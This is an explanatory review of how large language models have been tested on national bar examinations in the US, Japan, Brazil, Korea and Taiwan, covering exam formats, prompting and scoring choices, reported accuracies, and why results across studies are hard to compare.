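# Evaluating large language models on national bar examinations: reported results, scoring methods and the limits of cross-model comparison

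## What a bar examination contains and how a model is made to sit one

A bar examination is the test a law graduate must pass to get a licence to practise law. Since 2022, researchers and AI companies have also been giving bar examinations to large language models. These are programs, such as OpenAI's GPT series, that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can use that ability to answer questions. People often use the scores as shorthand for how much law a model knows. The scores need careful reading because countries examine their lawyers in quite different ways, and because whoever runs the test has to turn the paper into text, decide how to put the questions to the model, and convert its replies into a mark.

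*GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (Bommarito and Katz, 2022) reports that human candidates in the US usually complete seven years of higher education, including three in law school, and then spend weeks or months cramming for the examination. About one in five still fails at the first attempt. The examination supports decisions about whether candidates have the minimum competence for entry-level practice, according to The Bar Examiner (2026), the magazine of the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes most US bar examination material.

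Evaluators like these examinations mostly because they supply hundreds of difficult questions, human results for comparison, and an official answer key, so a team need not hire lawyers to determine the correct answers. The NCBE figures that Bommarito and Katz reproduce put the average student at 68% on the US multiple-choice paper, with subject averages ranging from 59% in civil procedure to 72% in constitutional law. Japan's Ministry of Justice publishes more detail. Its report on that year's short-answer paper, *令和８年司法試験（短答式試験）の結果* (2026), gives an average of 118.1 points out of 175 for 3,822 examinees, along with the number of people at each total among those who met every subject minimum.

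Evaluators also like bar examinations because the questions are public, though more so in some countries than in others. Japan's Ministry of Justice posts past papers with their answer keys. In the United States, NCBE's *Preparing for the MBE* describes a secure, copyrighted examination whose questions nobody may copy or disclose. NCBE releases only retired questions. It offers a few papers from the 1990s for free and sells more recent ones. Bommarito and Katz worked from purchased material that they could not share, so anyone who wanted to check their work had to buy the same documents for about $300.

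### Three examinations

Each US state or territory licenses its own lawyers, but 42 jurisdictions now use the Uniform Bar Examination (UBE). The Multistate Bar Examination (MBE), a multiple-choice paper, makes up half of the total score. According to The Bar Examiner's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)*, essays make up 30%, and two performance tasks, in which the examinee works through a practical scenario, make up 20%. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) marks the MBE, and the jurisdictions grade the rest.

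The MBE has 200 questions, of which 175 are scored, 25 in each of seven subjects. The other 25 are trial questions, which examinees cannot tell from the scored ones. Each question has four options, and the examinee picks the best. Examinees lose no points for wrong answers, so they have no reason to leave a question blank.

This format is being phased out. Some jurisdictions switched to its successor, the NextGen UBE, in July 2026, while others will use the older examination until February 2028. NCBE has announced that multiple-choice questions on the new examination will have four to six options and one or more correct answers, so scores on that part will not be directly comparable with MBE scores.

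Japan's bar examination has a short-answer paper and a written paper. Candidates qualify to sit it by completing a graduate law school or passing a preliminary examination, and those who pass the bar examination must still finish a period of legal training, as Choi, Kasai and Sakaguchi explain in *Evaluating GPT in Japanese Bar Examination*. Under a 2005 Ministry of Justice decision, *司法試験における問題数及び点数等について*, the short-answer paper covers constitutional law (about 20 items, 50 points), civil law (about 36 items, 75 points) and criminal law (about 20 items, 50 points), for a total of 175 points.

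To pass the short-answer paper, an examinee needs both a total above a mark that the authorities set each year (99 in 2026) and at least 40% in every subject. The subject minimums are 20 points in constitutional law, 30 in civil law and 20 in criminal law. In 2026, 315 examinees missed the minimum in constitutional law alone.

The written paper in Japan's bar examination carries 800 points, spread over public law, civil law, criminal law and an elective subject. Examinees have typed their answers on a computer since 2026, according to the leaflet *司法試験・司法試験予備試験のデジタル化* (2026). Under the Ministry of Justice's rules on format and marking, *司法試験の方式・内容等について* (2023), the written paper has eight times the weight of the short-answer paper. The examiners multiply the written score by 1400/800 and add the short-answer score, for a maximum of 1,575. Choi and colleagues tested models only on the short-answer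 paper because it is easy to mark. That is reasonable, but passing that paper is only the first stage of the examination, and the written paper accounts for eight ninths of the final score.

Brazil's bar examination is named after the national bar association, the Ordem dos Advogados do Brasil (OAB), and runs three times a year. *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (Pires, Malaquias Junior and Nogueira, 2025) describes its two phases. The first has 80 multiple-choice items. In the second, candidates work in one of seven areas of law, which they chose when they registered. They read a case, decide what kind of legal document it calls for, such as a lawsuit or an appeal, and write that document for up to 5 points. They then answer four questions worth 1.25 points each, and need six of the ten points to pass. The examining board publishes a model answer and a table of points for each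 question, which makes the OAB unusually convenient for testing legal writing.

### Two items side by side

To show how the US and Japanese formats differ, the table paraphrases a public US sample question that Bommarito and Katz reprint and a Japanese question from Shin (2026), *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination*.

| | US item (evidence) | Japanese item (constitutional law) |
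|---|---|---|
| Task | A train hit a man's car at a crossing, and he is suing the railroad. Did the train sound its whistle? A neighbour who was not there that day will testify that the train always whistles when she is at home. Is her testimony admissible? | Here are three statements about rights in criminal procedure. In light of Supreme Court precedent, write 1 for each correct statement and 2 for each incorrect one. |
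| Choices or statements | (A) No, she has no personal knowledge of the accident. (B) No, habit evidence applies to people and not to businesses. (C) Yes, it shows what the railroad routinely does. (D) Yes, it sums up what she perceived at the time. | (A) Article 31 can reach administrative procedure, and where it does, the authority must always give prior notice and a chance to respond. (B) Article 35 protects private domains comparable to homes, papers and effects. (C) The protection against self-incrimination in Article 38 extends, in principle, to stating one's own name. |
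| Answer | C | 2, 1, 2 |

The US examinee records one choice per question and none of the legal reasoning behind it, which may take several steps. The Japanese examinee judges whether each of three separate statements is true or false and records all three judgments. All three must be correct for the answer to be right, although the official rules give partial credit on some items.

Not every Japanese item works this way. In ten of the 20 items in the Ministry of Justice's 2026 constitutional-law paper, *短答式試験問題集［憲法］*, the examinee judges each of three statements separately. These items are worth 3 points each, and the other ten are worth 2. Eight of the 2-point items list all eight true/false patterns for three statements, and the examinee picks one. The remaining two give five statements and five possible pairs, and the examinee must pick the pair in which both statements are correct, or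 both incorrect.

Examinees can use elimination on items whose answer options are pairs of statements. Choi and colleagues reprint one on contracts made by minors and by adults under guardianship, in which the examinee must find the two false statements. The first statement appears in only two of the five pairs, so an examinee who knows it is false can discard three options and can finish without judging the third or fourth statement. A correct answer therefore does not always show that the examinee, human or machine, could judge every statement in the item.

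### From past paper to score

An evaluation begins with an exam paper, and teams choose different ones. Bommarito and Katz used an NCBE practice examination dated 2019. Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025), in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, licensed a 200-item simulated paper from JD Advising, a test-preparation company. Pires and colleagues used three OAB editions whose written phases all fell in 2024, after the known training cutoffs of their models. A training cutoff is the date at which a model's main training data end. If an exam paper is older than that, its questions, and perhaps its answers, may have been in the training data.

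Next, researchers convert the exam paper to text. Bommarito and Katz ran a program that extracted each question with its four options and stored the answer key separately. Choi and colleagues converted the ministry's papers and keys to JSON, a plain-text format with labelled fields. A more consequential choice with Japanese papers is whether to keep each item whole or split it into true/false statements, which changes the task but leaves the legal content much the same. Shin kept each item whole and recorded its official points. JBE-QA, an existing dataset that Shin uses for comparison, splits the items into 2,770 true/false statements. Choi and colleagues did both, testing whole items first and then 915 rewritten true/false questions.

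The next step is writing the prompt, which is the text the model receives. It usually contains instructions as well as the question, and teams write these instructions very differently. Shin's prompt opens with "You are a test taker solving the Japanese bar examination" and requires an answer with no explanation. Pires and colleagues gave their models the instructions that human candidates get, including the warning against leaving any identifying mark on the script. Bommarito and Katz tried seven prompt styles on the same questions, such as asking for a single answer, an answer with an explanation, or a ranking of the best three options. Fernandes and colleagues varied whether the model explained itself before or after choosing. That order can matter because a model produces its text from left to right, so only an explanation that comes first can shape the choice.

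A prompt may also include worked examples. The test is called few-shot if there are a few and zero-shot if there are none. Choi and colleagues put five questions from the 2018 paper, with their answers, before every test question, mainly so that the models would copy the answer format. Shin tested the same base model with five examples and with none. Some teams also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of questions like those in the test. The score then applies to the fine-tuned model, not the one the public can use.

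Of the technical settings, temperature is the one that papers report most often. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each candidate token *i* it computes a score *z<sub>i</sub>*, and it then draws a token at random with probability

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*),

where *T* is the temperature. Suppose "C" scores one unit higher than "B". At a temperature of 1 the model prefers C by odds of about 2.7 to 1, and at 0.25 by about 55 to 1. At zero it simply takes the top-scoring token every time, so in principle the same question always gets the same answer. Bommarito and Katz tried five temperatures from 0 to 1; Pires and colleagues generated their models' answers at 0.7.

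Reasoning is a newer setting and probably a more important one. A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Pires and colleagues describe OpenAI's o1 in these terms, and note that the extra text takes more computation and costs the user more. Many recent models let the user turn reasoning on or off, or choose how much of it to allow, so two teams can test a model of the same name and get quite different behaviour. Asking an ordinary model to explain its answer is a weaker intervention, because it changes only the prompt and not the training.

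Researchers also have to choose how to run the model. Fernandes and colleagues processed each question independently so that nothing could carry over from one to the next. Shin added a second pass in which the same model saw its own answer again, with instructions to change it only if it was clearly wrong. The number of runs also matters, because two runs can differ at any temperature above zero. Shin ran every variant three times and reported the average, lowest and highest scores. Bommarito and Katz ran 107 sample examinations across their prompts and settings, and their headline figure comes from the best combination. The best of many results tends to be higher than what a user would get from a single try, so it should not be compared with another team's average.

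After the run, a program has to find the answer in each of the model's replies. In the Bommarito and Katz study, fewer than 1% of replies strayed from the requested format, and extra rules in the program handled those. But Fernandes and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning, 43% of replies from Llama 2, a small open model from Meta, and 30% of those from its successor, Llama 3, were malformed. If a team counts unreadable replies as wrong, its score measures how well the model follows the format as well as how much law it knows. A program that accepted more variation in format would give the same model a higher score.

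The team then marks each MBE item by comparing one letter with the key. For a Japanese item, it can require an exact match between the whole answer and the key, or it can follow the official points. A person or a second language model grades written answers.

Last, many teams convert the mark into a form people recognise. In the United States, they estimate a scaled score, which adjusts for the difficulty of a particular sitting. In Japan, they add up the points and check both the total and the subject minimums. Teams that report only a percentage correct skip this check, which can decide whether a model passes. In 2024, a model with 110 points overall but 19 in constitutional law would have exceeded the pass mark of 93 but failed for missing the subject minimum.

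## Reported multiple-choice results from 2022 to 2026

Most published bar-exam results are accuracies on multiple-choice items, meaning the share that a model answered correctly. GPT-3.5 got half the items right on a US practice paper in December 2022, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash has since reached 98% on the first phase of Brazil's examination. These two results do not show steady improvement across bar exams. The best model in a 2025 study of Korea's lawyers' examination got 56%, and models that do well on US law can do badly on another country's.

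### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the MBE

Bommarito and Katz found that GPT-3.5, with the best prompt and settings, scored 50.3% on a complete practice MBE. Random guessing would be expected to score 25%, and the average student scores 68%.

The best prompt asked the model to rank its top three answers, and only the first choice counted towards the score. Bommarito and Katz had no firm explanation for why this worked better than simply asking for an answer, but they guessed that it suited a model that was good at rejecting wrong options. The headline figure depends partly on the choice of prompt but little on temperature. With this prompt, average accuracy was 49.9% at a temperature of zero, 50.2% at 0.5 and 49.8% at 1.

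They also tried fine-tuning the model on 200 simulated bar questions, both with and without explanations of the answers. All six fine-tuned versions did worse than the original. Good training data was scarce, and they did not pursue fine-tuning further.

Accuracy varied a lot by subject. The model got 63% in evidence, where students average 65%, and 62% in torts, where they average 71%. Bommarito and Katz count both as passing rates, because 58–62% on the MBE is enough in many states for a candidate who does adequately on the rest of the examination. The MBE has no separate pass mark for each subject, so this is only a rough comparison. The model got 52% in civil procedure, 49% in constitutional law, and 45% in both contracts and real property. In criminal law it got 35%, about half the student average of 71%.

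A low score could mean that the model lacked the legal knowledge, or that the deliberately tricky wording of the questions led it to a wrong answer. To tell these apart, Bommarito and Katz checked how often the right answer was among the model's first two or three choices. It was in the first two 71% of the time and in the first three 88%, which they took to confirm a general understanding of law. The evidence is weaker than those percentages suggest. When the model's first choice was wrong, its second was right about 42% of the time, compared with 33% for a random pick from the three remaining options. In civil procedure, the top three choices included the right answer for 79% of items, compared with 75% for three of the four options picked at random.

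Bommarito and Katz thought it quite possible that a language model would pass within 18 months. It took less than three. In *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, a 2023 preprint published in 2024, Katz, Bommarito and two colleagues reported that GPT-4 answered about 76% of MBE items correctly. It beat the human average in five of the seven subjects, whereas GPT-3.5 had not beaten it in any. (The well-known claim that GPT-4 outscored about 90% of candidates concerns the whole UBE, essays included.)

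A year later, *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) reported that GPT-4o, OpenAI's next main model, answered 15 of 20 sample MBE questions correctly. This score of 75% is close to GPT-4's, but each question is worth five percentage points, so the test is too short to show which model is better. The paper also recommends GPT-4o to bar candidates as a study tool, though 20 questions are weak evidence for that recommendation.

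### Korean and Taiwanese law

Models scored much lower on Korean law. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO*, tested them on the multiple-choice parts of 14 Korean professional licensing examinations, including 150 items from the lawyers' examination. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on had the best score on those items, 56.00% (84 correct). With reasoning off, it got 80 right. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 50.00% and its reasoning model o1 got 49.33%. DeepSeek R1 had the highest average across the 14 examinations of any open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), but it scored only 38.00% on the lawyers' examination.

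Korea's lawyers' examination has no fixed pass mark because a certain proportion of candidates, those with the highest scores, pass. Hong and colleagues used the usual cut-off of 900 points out of 1,660, about 54%, which is equivalent to 82 correct answers on 150 items. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cleared it by two items with reasoning on and missed it by two with reasoning off. Every other model scored below it.

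The same models did very well in medicine. o1 scored 96.67% on the physicians' examination, nearly twice its score on the lawyers' examination, so the Korean language is unlikely to have been the main obstacle. Hong and colleagues also compared these results with scores on US-based test questions that OpenAI had translated into Korean. The two sets of scores were close in medicine but far apart in law. This makes sense because laws, such as those on contracts, differ between the two countries, while medicine deals with the same human biology. A translated US law test is therefore a poor guide to how a model will do on Korean law.

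Three models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, scored above 85% on the pharmacists' examination but failed because they missed the minimum score in its law subject. Subject minimums like this also explain why o1 passed only ten of the 14 examinations despite having the highest average accuracy, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning passed twelve.

Reasoning gave mixed results on the lawyers' examination. With it, Qwen3-30B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 26.00% to 37.33%, but EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the Korean company LG, fell from 43.33% to 39.33%. Reasoning helped much more consistently on the accountants' examination, which involves more calculation. It is probably less useful when a model has not learned the rule that a question requires.

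The language of the instructions could greatly affect a model's score. Some models did worse with Korean instructions, so Hong and colleagues tested those models with both Korean and English instructions and reported the results for the language with the higher average. For Meta's Llama 4 Scout, accuracy over all 14 examinations was 58.14% with English instructions and 28.74% with Korean ones. The Llama 4 models did not follow the required answer format, which may account for much of that gap.

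Results from Taiwan are more recent and higher. In *TW-LegalBench*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 16,493 four-option items from official examinations held between 2020 and 2024. They asked each model to reason before answering, gave no worked examples, and counted replies in the wrong format as errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 81.0%, followed by GPT-5 with 76.7% and GPT-5.2 with 73.9%. The best open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, got 69.1%, and the older GPT-4o got 66.2%. The gap of almost three points between GPT-5 and the newer GPT-5.2 is unlikely to be due to chance on this many items, so a later release can be worse at a particular country's law.

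The items cover 18 professional fields, including the civil service and the police as well as the legal professions, and the published accuracies do not separate out the bar items, so they are not strictly bar-exam scores. A score on the bar items alone could be higher or lower. Some of the other examinations are entry-level papers on general legal concepts, on which models did fairly well, while others test obscure administrative rules that a practising lawyer may never need. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 89.4% of the constitutional-law items correctly but only 78.1% of the administrative-law items, where there are far more statutes and they change often.

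The models' scores also can't be compared directly with human scores, because Taiwan's Ministry of Examination publishes only overall admission scores, which combine law with subjects such as English and essay writing. Chen, Yeh and colleagues averaged the admission cut-offs to estimate that a candidate would need roughly 70–80%. The best model scored just above this range, but the estimate is crude.

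All 13 models got the same 290 items wrong. Many of these test little-known statutes, such as the one that sets up the National Palace Museum, but a few test the ordinary Civil Code. In one, a widower gives one son NT$1.5 million to study abroad and the other NT$1.5 million to open a shop, then dies leaving NT$3 million, and the examinee must work out how much the first son inherits. Eleven models answered NT$1.5 million, which would be right if the law treated the two gifts alike, and the other two answered NT$0.75 million. The official answer is NT$2.25 million, because Article 1173 of the code treats the shop money, but not the study money, as an advance on the inheritance. Adding the shop money back makes the estate NT$4.5 million, and each son is entitled to half. The second son has already received NT$1.5 million of his share.

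The larger models can easily do the arithmetic in this question, but they missed a specific rule of Taiwanese law. In another check that supports this explanation, Chen, Yeh and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the 2024 items into English and Simplified Chinese. GPT-4o's overall accuracy stayed about the same in all three versions, but its scores shifted in particular areas. In English, it did better on statutes with close American counterparts, such as the rules on officials declaring their property, and worse on areas with many local thresholds, such as tax.

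*Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) uses a smaller Taiwanese set of only bar items, with 118 civil law and 120 criminal law questions from the 2022 and 2025 examinations. Each item comes with its governing statutory provision, so the researchers can check whether a model that picks the right option also knows the legal basis for it. But they chose their four models to represent common kinds of use, such as running a model on one's own computer, and did not try to include the strongest ones. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, was already two years old.

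### Brazil and the current state of the record

Brazil's first phase is at the other extreme. An aggregator's copy of OABench, a study of models on that examination, gives accuracies from 73.3% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 97.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. The exact figures deserve some caution because the copy is second-hand. If they are right, Gemini 3 Flash would miss fewer than two items on a typical 80-item paper, and DeepSeek V3.2 would miss about 21.

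The higher score on the Brazilian examination may mean that Brazilian law is easier for models than Korean law. It could also be because Gemini 3 Flash is a newer model than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or because the Brazilian examination is easier for everyone. Separating these explanations would require running the same models on both examinations. The table lists the main results so far.

| Examination | Items and year of paper | Models and accuracy | Tested by |
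|---|---|---|---|
| US MBE | Full practice paper dated 2019 | GPT-3.5: 50.3% | Bommarito and Katz |
| US MBE | Practice items | GPT-4: about 76% | Katz and colleagues |
| US MBE | 20 sample items, 2023 booklet | GPT-4o: 75% | *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* |
| Korean lawyers' examination | 150 items, 2024 or earlier | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 56.0% with reasoning, 53.3% without; GPT-4.1: 50.0%; o1: 49.3% | Hong and colleagues |
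| Taiwanese legal examinations in 18 fields | 16,493 items, 2020–2024 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 81.0%; GPT-5: 76.7%; GPT-5.2: 73.9%; Qwen3-235B: 69.1%; GPT-4o: 66.2% | Chen, Yeh and colleagues |
| Brazilian OAB, first phase | 80 items per paper | Gemini 3 Flash: 97.9%; DeepSeek V3.2: 73.3% | OABench |

Of these examinations, only Brazil's first phase is clearly near its ceiling. When a model misses only one or two questions per paper, the examination can measure little further improvement, and an ambiguous question or an error in the answer key can lower the score as much as a real gap in knowledge. Scores on the Korean and Taiwanese examinations were still well below the maximum when these teams ran their tests. The MBE results in the table end with a 2024 model, so they don't establish whether today's best models are near the ceiling on that examination.

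Newer models have superseded every model in the table. Anthropic has followed Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 5, OpenAI has followed GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, DeepSeek has moved from V3.2 to V4, and these companies have kept releasing models since. Current models would probably do better on the Korean and Taiwanese items, perhaps much better, but GPT-5.2 scored lower than GPT-5, so this may not be true of every new model.

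Some teams have also used newer exams. In Japan, Shin had already fine-tuned a model that scored above the official pass mark. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) includes the 2026 short-answer exam, on which successful candidates averaged 126.2 points out of 175.

The most useful recent MBE test is probably the one in *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026). The team, mainly from Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, trained the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B further and compared the resulting model with several recent ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. All the models received identical prompts and had similar reasoning settings. The test set has 608 four-option items, about three times as many as a full MBE paper, and the models reason in writing before they answer.

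The paper's main results combine the MBE with eleven other tasks into a single score for legal reasoning. The other tasks include answering Swiss law-school questions, matching a citation to what the cited case decided, and spotting the legal issue in posts from an online advice forum. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 75.2 on this composite, the Thomson model 73.2, GPT-5.4 68.4 and the original Qwen3.5 66.5. These are not bar-exam scores, so the gap between GPT-5.4's 68.4 and GPT-4's 76% on the MBE is not evidence that OpenAI's models have become worse at law since 2023.

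## What counts as a correct answer: statements, whole questions and points

A model may judge some statements in a Japanese short-answer item correctly and others incorrectly, so its score depends on what counts as a correct answer. Researchers have scored single statements, scored whole items by exact match, and added up official points, which give partial credit for nearly correct answers. They have tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on Japanese bar questions using all three methods. It did fairly well on single statements, got about 40% of whole items right, and earned 67 of 175 points, below the 93 needed to pass.

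### Single statements

*JBE-QA* (Cao, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) splits the short-answer papers from 2015 to 2024 into 3,464 true-or-false statements. (The 2,770 statements that Shin used for training are about four fifths of this set.) The model sees one statement at a time, along with the subject, the topic and any background facts from the original item. It must reply with only 1 for true or 0 for false.

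Cao and colleagues dropped 52 items that do not fit this format, 46 of them from criminal law. The criminal-law paper has about 20 items a year, so the dataset leaves out nearly a quarter of the criminal-law items over ten years. This omission alone makes it impossible to convert a score on these statements into official points.

The team tested 26 models, counting three Claude models twice because it ran them with and without reasoning. It gave each model one run with no examples and one with four, and reported F1 scores instead of accuracy. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's "true" verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of the true statements that the model finds:

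F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of true statements the model labels true, FP the number of false statements it labels true, and FN the number of true statements it labels false. Suppose a test has 50 true and 50 false statements, and a model mislabels ten of each. Its F1 is 80/100, or 0.80, which in this case equals its accuracy. Labeling every statement true would give an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 0.67, while labeling every statement false would give the same accuracy but an F1 of zero. An F1 of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that a model labeled 75% of the statements correctly.

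Because F1 favours models that lean towards "true", *XLaw-JP-27B* also reports the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). This takes account of TN, the false statements that the model correctly calls false:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect set of verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the answer key. The choice of measure can change a close ranking. On the statement set, XLaw-JP-27B has a higher MCC than Google's Gemma 4 12B (0.615 against 0.598), but their F1 scores are nearly equal (0.785 and 0.786).

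The table gives the leading results from Cao and colleagues, with two lower-scoring models for comparison. A reply counts as readable if the program found the bare 1 or 0 that the prompt specified.

| Model | F1, zero-shot | F1, four-shot | Readable replies, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning | 0.814 | 0.861 | 87.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | 0.077 | 0.828 | 4.0% |
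| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.602 | 0.799 | 64.8% |
| GPT-5 | 0.794 | 0.783 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning | 0.780 | 0.776 | 99.2% |
| o3 | 0.769 | 0.762 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.055 | 0.751 | 2.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.724 | 0.731 | 98.9% |
| Swallow-3.3-70B (open-weight) | 0.692 | 0.731 | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning came first in both settings. Swallow-3.3-70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 with further training on Japanese text, had the best score of any open-weight model. Some zero-shot scores are extremely low for reasons that have little to do with law, as explained at the end of this section.

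Statement scoring can show exactly which rule a model has missed, while an exact-match score on a five-statement item would show only that the answer was wrong. In one case, a man who lives alone burns down his own insured house to collect the insurance, and the model must decide whether he is guilty of arson of an uninhabited building belonging to another person. The correct answer is yes, but every model got it wrong, with or without examples. Japanese case law treats a building as uninhabited if nobody but the offender lives there, and Article 115 of the Penal Code treats an insured building as another person's even when the owner sets the fire. The best model's written reasoning missed both rules, treating the house as inhabited because the man lived in it and as not belonging to another person because he owned it.

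### Whole items and partial credit

Shin objected that splitting the items changes the examination, because a human candidate has to get a whole combination right. Shin therefore kept 460 items from the 2019–2024 examinations intact and scored the answers by both exact match and official points.

Examinees can earn partial credit when an item asks for three or more separate judgments. According to Shin, an examinee loses two points for one error and all points for two. A 3-point item with three statements therefore earns 1 point after one error. A 4-point item with five statements earns 2 points after one error and none after two, even though three of the five judgments are right. If the examinee has to pick one numbered option, the answer earns either full points or none.

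Shin prints some of the models' answers to two such items. One item concerns Article 22 of the Constitution and has statements about foreign residents' freedom to travel abroad, the nature of the freedom of residence, and the eviction of gang members from municipal housing. The other gives five short cases involving a lottery ticket, banknotes, an entrance examination and a cheque. In both, 1 stands for a correct statement and 2 for an incorrect one.

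| Item | Model's answer | Statements right | Exact match | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 (key 211) | 211 | 3 of 3 | Yes | 3 |
| | 221 | 2 of 3 | No | 1 |
| | 112 | 1 of 3 | No | 0 |
| Forgery (key 22121) | 22121 | 5 of 5 | Yes | 4 |
| | 21121 | 4 of 5 | No | 2 |
| | 21122 | 3 of 5 | No | 0 |

The base GPT-4.1, with worked examples and a second pass to check its answers, gave 221 and 21122. It judged five of the eight statements correctly (63%), matched neither key (0%) and earned 1 point out of 7 (14%). A version that Shin had fine-tuned on past papers gave 211 and 21121. It judged seven statements correctly (88%), matched one of the two keys (50%) and earned 5 points (71%). The fine-tuned version leads by 25 percentage points when scored by statements, 50 by exact match and 57 by points.

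Two items are far too few to rank models, but a short calculation shows that the pattern is general. Suppose a model judges each statement correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent. On a three-statement, 3-point item, it gets every statement right with probability *p*³ and earns an average fraction *p*³ + *p*²(1 − *p*) = *p*² of the points. On a five-statement, 4-point item, it gets every statement right with probability *p*⁵ and earns an average fraction *p*⁵ + 2.5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) of the points.

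| Statements right | Three statements: exact match | Three statements: points | Five statements: exact match | Five statements: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 42% | 56% | 24% | 44% |
| 90% | 73% | 81% | 59% | 75% |
| 95% | 86% | 90% | 77% | 88% |

Real errors are not independent, because the statements in an item share a topic and a model tends to get them right or wrong together. Actual exact-match scores should therefore be somewhat higher than these. Still, a model can judge three out of four statements correctly and fail the exam paper, and a modest improvement in statement accuracy can produce a large increase in points.

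### Shin's experiment

Shin fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on whole items from 2019 to 2023 and tested it on the 2024 paper, which has 77 items. Another version was trained on JBE-QA's separate statements instead. A multi-agent version divided the work among four copies of the model, which looked up similar past questions, filtered them, extracted general rules and wrote the answer. In the second pass, which Shin calls self-verification, the model checks its own answer. All figures are averages over three runs.

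| Version of GPT-4.1 | Exact match | Points out of 175 (range) | Constitutional law, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, zero-shot | 40.4% | 67.0 (65–68) | 8.0 |
| Base, few-shot | 39.0% | 68.3 (63–71) | 8.0 |
| Base, few-shot, with self-verification | 41.6% | 76.3 (76–77) | 9.7 |
| Fine-tuned on statements | 37.7% | 64.0 (62–66) | 8.0 |
| Fine-tuned on statements, with self-verification | 42.3% | 80.7 (78–82) | 21.0 |
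| Fine-tuned on whole items | 46.8% | 92.3 (91–93) | 20.3 |
| Fine-tuned on whole items, with self-verification | 49.4% | 94.7 (94–96) | 22.3 |
| Multi-agent, same fine-tuned model in each role | 40.3% | 75.7 (74–79) | 19.3 |

The pass mark was 93 points, and the best version passed with only 38 of its 77 answers fully correct. This is possible because 93 is 53% of the available points, items carry different weights, and some wrong answers earn partial credit. Weighting and partial credit also mean that systems with similar exact-match rates can earn different scores. The base model and the multi-agent system both matched the key on about 40% of items, but the multi-agent system earned almost nine points more.

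Fine-tuning on separate statements left the model slightly worse than the base model. Shin concluded that such training teaches isolated facts but not how to combine them. That may be true, but one sample answer suggests a simpler problem, since the statement-trained model answered the three-statement Article 22 item with 1112, which has one digit too many. With self-verification, its score rose by 16.7 points to 80.7, above the base model's score with the same second pass, and 13 of the added points came in constitutional law. The training may well have taught the model some law while damaging its ability to write an answer in the required form.

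Constitutional law was the best subject for the base model, GPT-4.1, on single statements, with a zero-shot F1 of 0.739 against 0.722 in civil law and 0.719 in criminal law. On whole items, however, it earned 8 out of 50 points in constitutional law, roughly what guessing would earn, compared with 32 out of 75 in civil law and 27 out of 50 in criminal law. Strict marking alone probably can't explain the low constitutional law score. If the model judged about 70% of statements correctly, it should have earned around half the points on items with three separate answers.

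One likely cause is that the whole-item task is harder as well as more strictly marked. Shin's prompt forbade any explanation, so before writing anything the model had to make three judgments and, on some items, match them to a numbered list of patterns. A formatting or scoring fault is also possible, since three different versions averaged exactly 8.0 in this subject.

Constitutional law shows the same reversal for other models. In JBE-QA, it was the best or second-best subject for every model. *XLaw-JP-27B* scored its own system on whole exam papers, and the system earned 87% of the points in civil law, 80% in criminal law and only 49% in constitutional law. According to the paper, this is because constitutional questions depend on reasoning from case law, while the system mostly looks up statutes. Item format probably contributes too. The system earned 86% of the points on items that ask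 for the correct pair of statements, but 33% on items whose options are complete true/false combinations. Eight of the 20 constitutional-law items in the 2026 exam use the true/false combination format.

The scoring unit can reverse a ranking. On 200 statements from JBE-QA, Qwen3-Swallow 32B, an open-weight reasoning model specialised in Japanese, beat XLaw-JP-27B by 0.660 to 0.537 in MCC. On the whole 2026 paper, with the same retrieval system supplying statutes and cases to both models, it scored 82 points in a single run, while XLaw-JP-27B averaged 115.8 over four. Runs of the same system differed by 10 to 16 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 34. A law firm that wants to check individual legal propositions could reasonably choose a different model from a researcher who wants to know which model would pass the examination.

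### The claim of a first pass

Shin described the 2024 result as the first known case of a language model passing the Japanese bar examination with the exam's questions and scoring rules unchanged. Shin (2026) repeats the claim in *自己検証 LLMによる日本司法試験短答式試験合格*, a Japanese conference version of the study.

Given the average and range, the three runs must have scored 94, 94 and 96, so two passed by one point and the third by three. Items on this paper are typically worth 2 to 4 points, so two of the runs could have failed with one more wrong answer. The reported scoring also contains at least one error. On the Article 22 item, the answer 121 has two errors and should earn 0 points under the rule. It does in two of Shin's columns, but it earns 1 point in another, the column for the statement-trained version. This may be only a misprint, but a one-point scoring error matters when the margins are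 this small.

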